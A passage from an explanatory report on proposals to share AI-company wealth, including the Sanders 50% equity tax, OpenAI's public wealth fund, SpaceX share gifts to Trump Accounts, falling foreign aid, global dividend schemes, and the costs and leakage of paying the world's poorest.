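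Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchases to the tax authority, which would make it harder for sellers to hide their sales.

The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund run by a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's solvency. They could use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would hurt Americans.

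Each year the fund would pay 5% of its market value to the Treasury. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. With about 343 million people in the country, the sum is

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

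$350 billion / 343 million = $1,020 per person

The average person in extreme poverty consumes less than that in a year. But ending extreme poverty at the current line of $3.00 a day might cost about $500 billion, so $350 billion would not be enough.

Americans might get smaller cheques than this, because the Treasury could also spend the money on health care, education and housing. If half the money went to services, each person would get $510.

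The fund would also need cash to pay out. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so it would probably have to sell shares. If it sold shares to cover the whole 5%, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and the commission would lose much of its voting power. The price of the remaining shares would have to rise by about 5.3% a year to keep the fund's value steady.

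The bill has not passed. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it in June as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Who would come out ahead

If everyone gets an equal payment, most of the money goes to people who are not poor. About 11% of Americans live below the official poverty line, so they would get about 11 cents of each dollar. If the same $350 billion went only to them, each would get more than $9,000.

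But the tax would fall mainly on rich people, who own most of the stock. Someone with $10,000 in AI shares would lose half of them. At a 5% return, the lost shares would have earned $250 a year, so a payment of $1,020 would leave that person $770 a year better off. The break-even point is about $41,000 in AI shares, including any held through a pension. Most Americans own less than that, so most would gain if the whole payout went to cheques and share prices held up. A family of four with no shares would get $4,080 a year, enough to lift many families just below the poverty line above it.

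Paying everyone also has the practical and political advantages of any citizen dividend. Congress could tax the payment so that richer people paid part of it back.

Sanders's argument for the tax makes it harder to justify limiting the payments to the United States. AI models learned from books, pictures and conversations from all over the world. Sanders told the Senate on 1 June that AI draws on what all of humanity has learned, so its wealth "must benefit humanity", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Humanity includes weavers in Bangladesh as well as office workers in Vermont, but only the office workers would get a payment.

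### A smaller stake, given voluntarily

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. AI companies would donate shares to start it. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports industry estimates that these donations would be 1% to 5% of each company. Anthropic has also suggested investment accounts for everyone and national funds that own stakes in AI companies.

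President Donald Trump told reporters in June that a public stake could be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The government already owned stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving shares in AI companies to the public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later raised the idea of giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI with Trump and two cabinet members. Other companies were meant to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. The talks were still "very preliminary" in early July, according to a person familiar with them quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*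 (2026).

A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American very little. If the company is worth $850 billion, the stake is worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $6. If all the companies covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $100. A fund could instead save its income for years and hope for enormous growth, but nobody would receive much soon.

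### Shares for children

The US already has one way of giving Americans shares. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children under 18 who have a Social Security number. The federal government puts $1,000 into the account of each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add money too, and contributions began in July 2026. The annual limit is $5,000 per child, but gifts from qualifying charities and governments do not count towards it, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025).

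At first the accounts could hold only funds that track the whole US stock market. Temporary rules issued in September 2026 allowed gifts of individual companies' shares, and a month later Elon Musk promised every child in the country a share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company (Bramwell, 2026, *Musk Plans to Gift SpaceX Shares to Kids Through Trump Accounts*). On 25 November SpaceX (2026) promised one newly issued share for every "currently active" account, subject to approvals.

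Two shares were worth about $255 that day. Lin (2026) calculates in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that giving two shares to each of nearly 70 million accounts would cost almost $18 billion. But the government opened more than 60 million of those accounts automatically, and parents must claim these accounts before managing them. SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts qualify. If only the accounts that families opened themselves qualified, the two gifts would be worth less than $2.6 billion.

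SpaceX plans to hand over its shares in December 2026, and Musk plans to give his own in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer them. The company's new shares would reduce existing owners' stakes by about 0.5% and their voting power by 0.1%, because the children's shares carry one vote each, while each share in Musk's main holding carries ten. Musk has since promised another share every year but has not explained how that would work.

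These gifts will do little to reduce poverty soon. Families generally cannot sell donated stock for five years, and the money is meant to stay in the account until the child is nearly 18. If a newborn's $255 grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $610 by the child's 18th birthday. By comparison, the expanded Child Tax Credit gave poor families at least $3,000 per child in one year, which they could spend on food and rent. Shares in one company are also riskier than a fund that holds shares in hundreds.

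Other donors have tried to reach children who need the money more. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 each to 25 million children aged ten or under in areas where the median income is below $150,000, a limit that excludes only the richest areas. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband promised more than two million children one share each, starting with 11- to 17-year-olds in lower-income areas.

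Britain's experience shows that a later government can end such accounts for new children, and that people can lose track of the accounts they have. Its Labour government gave children born from September 2002 a Child Trust Fund containing £250, or £500 for poorer families. The next government ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011. Children who already had accounts kept them, but in 2024 the tax authority said that more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed theirs, which held an average of about £2,200.

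Liam Byrne, a Labour MP and former Treasury minister, has proposed a dividend fund for Britain. Because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, Britain could not easily order them to hand over half their stock, a problem an American fund would not face. Britain could still tax their sales or buy their shares.

| Plan | Source of the money | Who would get it | Amount per person | Timing and status |
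|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | Everyone in the United States | Up to $1,020 a year | Stock due 90 days after enactment; not passed |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Donated shares, perhaps 1–5% | US citizens | About $100 a year if all companies gave 5% | No date; preliminary talks in July 2026 |
| SpaceX and Musk gifts | New shares and Musk's own | Children with Trump Accounts | About $255 once | Promised for December 2026 and June 2027 |
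| Federal deposit | Federal budget | US citizens born 2025–2028 | $1,000 once | In force |

### If share prices fall

The $7 trillion estimate depends on what investors expect AI companies to earn many years from now. The table shows how the payment under the Sanders bill would change with share prices. After the internet boom, Cisco's shares fell by slightly more than the fall shown in the last row.

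| Change in share prices | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,040 |
| No change | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| Fall by 85% | $1.05 trillion | $53 billion | $153 |

Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would not have paid for the shares, so it could not lose money it had invested. But the public would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any loss. A family that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would struggle if the payment fell to $600. Basing payments on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does, would slow the fall but not prevent it.

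The tax itself could also push share prices down, because investors might fear that a government that had taken half of a company once would do so again. Existing companies have already built their models, so a tax on their present value takes part of a windfall without undoing past work. But founders of new companies would know that they would lose half the stock once sales reached $200 million, so some would not start a company, and others would try to keep sales just below the limit. A rate that rose gradually with size would reduce this problem.

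### If companies leave

AI companies could try to avoid the tax by moving their headquarters abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or it kept most of its shareholders. This rule would probably stop most existing companies from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but it would do much less to stop researchers from founding their next company in London or Singapore.

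The companies could also challenge the bill in court. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes and limits some kinds of federal tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on companies' undistributed foreign profits but avoided deciding whether Congress can tax people's holdings. The bill calls its levy an excise tax, but judges could reject that label.

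### If the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company releases a profitable product. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of the company's models. Under the Sanders bill, this conflict of interest would be much larger, because every voter's payment would depend on AI share prices. A regulator who delayed a dangerous model might be blamed for reducing 343 million payments.

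Sanders sees public ownership as a way to control AI companies, because the fund's commissioners would have a legal duty to protect workers and public safety. It would help that the commissioners are separate from the agencies that regulate AI, but the same president could influence both. The commissioners' duty to keep the fund solvent could also conflict with their duty to protect the public. Non-voting shares would give the government less control over the companies, but it would still benefit from high share prices. Norway avoids much of this conflict of interest by investing its oil fund in thousands of companies abroad.

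### What voters think of such payments

Polls on basic income suggest that support depends on who gets the money and who pays. In 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans whether they supported a universal basic income to help people who lose their jobs to advances in AI. They were almost evenly divided, with 48% in favour. Among the supporters, 80% thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

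In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked, without mentioning AI, whether the federal government should provide a basic income of $1,000 a month to all adult citizens, whether or not they work. Of those surveyed, 45% were in favour and 54% were against. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and neither asked about taking companies' stock, so they are weak evidence about support for the Sanders bill. They do suggest that a dividend funded by companies would win support more easily than one funded by voters' own taxes.

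### How productive would AI have to be to fund a basic income?

A dividend of $1,020 a year is far too little to live on. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how much more productive AI would have to become before the government could pay every American adult $12,000 a year from the income of those who own automated machinery and software. These payments would cost about 11% of national output, roughly ten times the payout under the Sanders bill.

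In the model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. As AI becomes *γ* times as productive as earlier automation, the owners' share of national output rises from *R* to *Rγ*^(1/*σ*), where *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Operating costs use up a fraction *c* of that income, and the government collects a fraction *Θ* of what remains. Setting the government's revenue equal to *b*, the cost of the payment as a share of output, gives the level of productivity required:

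*γ* = ( *b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*)*R*) )^*σ*

Nayebi assumes that the government collects 14.5% of the income, close to the effective federal tax rate on companies, and that costs use up 60%. The other inputs are *σ* = 0.66 and figures on automation and investment that imply an *R* of about 0.14. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the government collected a third of the income instead, the requirement would fall to 3.2 times. Further increases in the government's share lower the requirement by less and less, so Nayebi concludes that full nationalisation is unnecessary.

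However, the 5.6 figure implies an impossible economy. After costs, the government would collect only 5.8% of the owners' income (0.145 × 0.4 = 0.058), so raising 11% of national output would require the owners' income to be 190% of national output. No improvement in AI would be enough at that rate of collection. The 3.2 figure is possible, but only if the owners receive 83% of national output, which leaves very little for wages. Oddly, better AI (a higher *γ*) in the model increases the owners' share but reduces total output if the number of machines and workers stays the same.

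The equation gives more sensible results for smaller payments. A payment the size of the Sanders payout, about 1.1% of US output, would require AI to be 1.2 times as productive as earlier automation, and the owners' income would be 19% of output. So a modest dividend could be affordable fairly soon, but a basic income that people could live on would require the government to collect a much larger share than it does now.

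Competition between AI companies lowers their profits, which makes money for dividends harder to raise. Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, but suggests that governments that break up dominant companies should find other ways to collect a share of the gains. Nayebi also warns against assuming that only the country that taxes an AI company has a rightful claim to its profits, since workers, data and natural resources from many countries help to produce them.

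## Could a windfall earned in rich countries be paid to the poor elsewhere?

The largest AI fortunes are in the United States and China, while most extremely poor people live in Sub-Saharan Africa. To move money from one to the other, the sending country has to let it leave and the receiving country has to let it in. Governments have done this for decades with foreign aid, but they now send much less than they did two years ago.

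### Countries too poor to redistribute

Help from abroad would matter less if every poor country could end extreme poverty by taxing its own rich. Fabre (2024) tested this in *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030*, using World Bank surveys of how consumption varies within each country. Fabre assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 3% a year from 2022 to 2030, faster than it has recently grown in the poorest countries. In the calculation, each government then takes all of each person's consumption above a cap and gives it to people living on less than $2.15 a day. The lower the cap needed to end extreme poverty, the less able the country is to do so alone.

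Five low-income countries could not raise enough even with a cap of $7 a day. In Madagascar, average consumption would be $2.02 a day, so sharing everything equally would leave everyone extremely poor. Even if its economy grew by 7% a year, the Democratic Republic of Congo would need a cap of $14 a day, which is less than the US poverty line of about $18 per person per day for a family of four.

Fabre also calculated how high more ordinary taxes would have to be to close the poverty gap. Nigeria would need an additional 20% tax on consumption above $6.85 a day, but low-income countries would need an average rate of 70%. India would need a 10% tax above the US poverty line if it grew by 7% a year.

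These figures overstate how much poor countries could do on their own, because they assume that taxes cost nothing to collect, that nobody works less and that officials know exactly who is poor. They also use the old poverty line, and more countries would fall short at $3.00 a day. The poorest countries therefore need either money from abroad or many more years of growth. Fabre finds that if officials knew exactly who was poor, only 0.14% of world income would have to be transferred between countries.

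### What donors promised and what they pay

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. The United States never accepted the target, and most countries that accepted it have missed it. In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7%.

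If all donors had met the target, aid would have been about $470 billion. The additional $295 billion is close to the $304 billion a year that would nearly end extreme poverty at the old line. But much aid is spent on other things. Donors spent $23 billion of the 2025 total on refugees inside their own countries. They and the European Union's institutions also gave Ukraine $44.9 billion, more than they gave directly to all the least developed countries combined.

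Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation, the largest drop on record. The United States, which closed its aid agency, USAID, that year, cut its aid by 57% and accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut aid. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts another fall of 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion at 2024 prices, or 0.23% of donors' income. Direct aid to Sub-Saharan Africa is falling faster, by 11.6%.

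Donors' income grew, so aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 if they had kept giving the same share of it. Many chose to spend more on defence instead, as SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) describes. The remaining aid also works less well, according to Otterstedt and De Fraia's *Aid is shrinking* (2026).

The deepest cuts are to health aid, which the OECD expects to fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. In Malawi, foreign money pays for about 60% of health spending, and direct health aid from donor governments is on course to halve.

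*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if aid keeps declining as it has, and 22.6 million if donors cut much more deeply. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute behind the study, considers the lower figure closer to the present path. A related paper, *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, reports that this figure assumes cuts of 11% a year. Aid fell faster than that over 2025 and 2026 together, but the OECD expects the decline to slow.

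The Center for Global Development estimated in December 2025 that the fall in US spending that year might cause 500,000 to 1 million deaths. All of these figures are estimates, not counts of deaths. The *Lancet Global Health* projection relies on a link between aid and death rates in 93 countries. That link may partly reflect other differences between the countries, and governments may replace some of the lost money. Even a death toll far below these estimates would be very large.

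### The IMF's reserves and the airline ticket tax

In August 2021 the International Monetary Fund created $650 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for dollars and other major currencies. The sum was several times larger than a year's aid. Governments could agree on it because no taxpayer had to give anything up and because it was just within the amount that the US Treasury could support without a vote in Congress.

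However, the IMF shares out new reserves according to each member's quota, which depends largely on the size of its economy. The United States received about $113 billion, or $340 per American, although it had little use for the money. Low-income countries received about $21 billion, roughly 3% of the total. If the IMF had shared the reserves equally among the world's people, each country would have received about $82 per person. Richer countries later pledged to pass on about $100 billion of their reserves, but mostly as loans. An AI fund that used the IMF's quotas would also give low-income countries only a small share.

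A much smaller scheme did send new money to poor people. In 2006 France began charging airline passengers a levy, from €1 for an economy seat within Europe to €40 for a business seat on a long flight. The money went mainly to Unitaid, an organisation that France, Brazil, Britain, Chile and Norway set up to improve treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. Chile, South Korea and several African countries introduced levies of their own. Unitaid's large orders helped cut the price of HIV drugs for children by well over half.

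The levy was easy to collect because airlines already charged other taxes on tickets, and few passengers noticed an additional euro. Each country could join without waiting for a treaty. But France raised only about €200 million a year, and it sharply increased its ticket tax in 2025 mainly to reduce its own budget deficit.

Governments could put a similar levy on AI. A 1% levy on Anthropic's sales would raise about $680 million a year at the company's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. European countries could tax the AI services sold to their residents, but the United States might retaliate. In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

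### Proposals for sharing AI wealth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, partly because inventions build on knowledge that people around the world created. They accept that their argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met, but people in extreme poverty are far from that point. They do not give a detailed plan for delivering the benefits, though others have tried to work out who should pay and how.

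The Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the gains from AI, has proposed a global dividend. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova describes a fund that would own assets on behalf of humanity and make regular payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities. The money could come from shares in AI companies, taxes on AI profits, or firms that replace many of their workers with AI. Yelizarova thinks the original windfall clause is too weak because companies can hide or reinvest their profits.

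Yelizarova wants each person to have a legal right to the payments. The model is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe that pays its members from casino income under tribal law. But the proposal does not settle who would run a global fund or which court would enforce such a right.

According to Yelizarova, rich states might agree to redistribute money to keep their economies going if AI destroyed jobs and people could no longer afford what companies sell. This is a good argument for paying people who buy a lot from those companies, but a weak one for paying villagers in Madagascar, who buy very little from them. A government worried about demand would probably pay its own citizens first.

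The *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026), from the World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, proposes a far larger scheme, a Global Justice Fund that would spend and invest about 10% of world output a year until 2060. Aid and the budgets of the UN, the IMF and the World Bank together come to less than 0.4%. Everyone in the world would have an equal say in the fund, whereas Europe, North America and Oceania now have four times as many votes at the IMF and World Bank as their share of the world's population would give them.

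The Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* sets out a yearly wealth tax that the richest 1% or so of the world's people would pay. It starts at about €1.1 million of wealth and reaches 20% at €550 million. An AI founder with shares worth $10 billion would owe $2 billion in the first year and, if the share price did not change, would have about $3.3 billion left after five years. Because founders could pay in shares, the tax would reach AI fortunes even when the companies made no profit.

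The fund would invest much of this money and use the rest for "country dividends". Each government would get the same amount per inhabitant, up to about €1,900 a year in the 2030s, to spend on climate investment, schools and health care. Governments would have to meet targets, including some for reducing inequality. Over the rest of the century the dividends would average 8.8% of output in Sub-Saharan Africa and 2.5% in Europe.

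Rich countries would get dividends too, because the plan needs their voters' support. The Global Justice Project's *Chapter 4. Political Strategies* projects that 85% to 95% of people in those countries would have higher incomes. It also projects that Europe, North America and Oceania would pay 0.8% of world output a year, net of the dividends they received. That is about five times the share that now goes to aid.

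The report calculates the numbers carefully, but such a wealth tax is politically unlikely. The closest precedents came after the two world wars. The report also considers going ahead without the United States or China, but the tax would then miss most of the largest AI fortunes.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) compares three things a country could share: the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished AI systems; and part of the money that AI earns. Sharing computing power could help a country build its own industry, but it could also help someone build something dangerous. Access to finished systems is cheaper to provide, but does little for a household without electricity. Money is the most flexible of the three, but it is also the easiest to steal.

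Dennis and colleagues also explain what a rich state might want in return, such as closer alliances or support for common rules on AI. This seems the most realistic motive for sharing, since it does not depend on generosity. But a rich state would offer most to the countries whose cooperation it needs, and those may not be the poorest.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Why a rich state might agree |
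|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust's global dividend | AI companies, firms that automate, or taxpayers | Not settled | To keep up demand and order if jobs disappear |
| Global Justice Fund | The richest 1% or so of people | All countries, with votes by population | Most of its own voters would gain |
| Sharing options in Dennis and colleagues | Governments or AI companies | Mostly the countries that own the AI | Allies, influence and common AI rules |

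Voters may be less of an obstacle than the aid cuts suggest. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) asked people about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions that would fund an equal payment to everyone on Earth. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it, even when told what it would cost a typical person in their country. But supporting a policy in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying for it, and few people vote based on foreign aid policy.

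### Sending $100 billion a year

Suppose rich countries did agree to send $100 billion a year to the 811 million people in extreme poverty. That is less than a third of what the Sanders bill would pay out in the United States. Each person would receive $123 a year, or 34 cents a day. If each dollar bought what $2 bought in the United States in 2021, their average consumption would rise by about a third, from $1.95 a day to about $2.62. That would be a large improvement, though it would not end extreme poverty.

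The fund could pay governments, which would pass the money on, or it could pay people directly through mobile money.

| | Through governments | Straight to phones |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A list of poor households, a working treasury and outside audits | Phones, registered SIM cards, agents with cash and permission to operate |
| Where money can leak | Officials, invented recipients and cuts in the government's own spending | Fees, dishonest staff or agents, and relatives who control the phone |
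| Who is likely to miss out | People the government ignores or dislikes | People without phones, especially women |
| How a hostile government could block it | Divert the money or refuse audits | Withdraw licences, shut down networks or impose a bad exchange rate |

The first route could lose a little of the money or most of it. If it lost the same share that World Bank aid to very aid-dependent countries seems to lose to offshore accounts, $92.5 billion would get through. If it lost the same share as Uganda's school grants did in the early 1990s, only $13 billion would. Payments to named people are harder to steal than school grants, so the true figure should be much closer to $92.5 billion.

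A government that passes on every dollar can still keep some of the benefit by spending less of its own money on the poor. Chunling Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for each dollar of health aid they received. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid (2012) found that this result depended on a few unusual observations, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A fund could require governments to maintain their own spending, but it would struggle to prove what they would have spent without the money.

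Paying people by phone would lose less money to officials but miss more people. Payment fees of up to 3% would take at most $3 billion. Fraud would still be possible. The charity GiveDirectly reported that some of its own staff had helped steal about $900,000 meant for more than 1,700 families in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Exclusion is a larger problem, as Togo's emergency payments showed.

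Direct payments still depend on the state, because phone companies need its permission to operate. On election day in 2016, Uganda's regulator ordered companies to switch off mobile money. A government could also take a share through the exchange rate. If a dollar is worth 2,000 shillings on the open market but the central bank makes the fund exchange it for 1,000, the state keeps half the money, even though every recipient is still paid on time. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha (2021) estimated that Syria's government took 51 cents of each aid dollar this way in 2020.

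If a fund stops paying a government that steals, it punishes the people it exists to help. A fund that could pay either through the government or by phone would have a better threat. It could pay through the government as long as independent surveys showed that the money was arriving, and otherwise switch to phones. This would work only where the government wanted the money enough not to block phone payments. In a war, neither route may work, and many of the poorest people live in countries at war.

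### Prices and exchange rates

Although the $100 billion is small for the world economy, it is large for the countries that would receive it. Suppose a hypothetical country has 20 million people, an output of $15 billion and exports of $3 billion a year. If 15 million of its people are extremely poor, they would get about $1.85 billion, or 12% of output. That would suddenly add about 60% to the foreign currency the country earns from exports.

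The fund has to exchange its dollars for shillings. If the central bank lets importers buy the dollars, the shilling gets stronger, which can cause Dutch disease. If a dollar falls from 1,000 shillings to 800, each recipient's $123 brings 98,400 shillings instead of 123,000. Coffee growers also get a fifth fewer shillings for their exports, and some of them may be as poor as the recipients. In return, imports get cheaper and the country can buy more of them.

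The central bank could instead keep the dollars and issue new shillings. This holds the exchange rate steady, but people then have more money and no additional imports to spend it on. Prices rise unless local farms and workshops can produce more. In the Kenyan cash experiment they could, and prices hardly moved, but that programme was worth less than 0.1% of national output.

The evidence on large inflows is mixed. Andrew Berg and colleagues at the IMF (2007) studied five African countries whose aid rose sharply and found little sign that their currencies strengthened, partly because central banks held on to many of the dollars. Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian (2011) found that where countries received more aid, industries that rely on exports grew more slowly than others. Harm to exporters is therefore a risk, but probably not a reason to refuse the money. Raising payments gradually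 over several years would give farmers time to plant more and traders time to bring in more goods.

Stopping the payments suddenly could do more damage than starting them suddenly. The currency would fall, making imported food and fuel more expensive just as people lost income they had come to rely on. If the annual $100 billion came from a fund that held only AI stocks and paid out a fixed share of its value, an 85% fall in their price would cut the payment to $15 billion. Keeping three years of payments in safe bonds would protect recipients for a while, but it would tie up $300 billion that the fund could otherwise have invested elsewhere or paid out.
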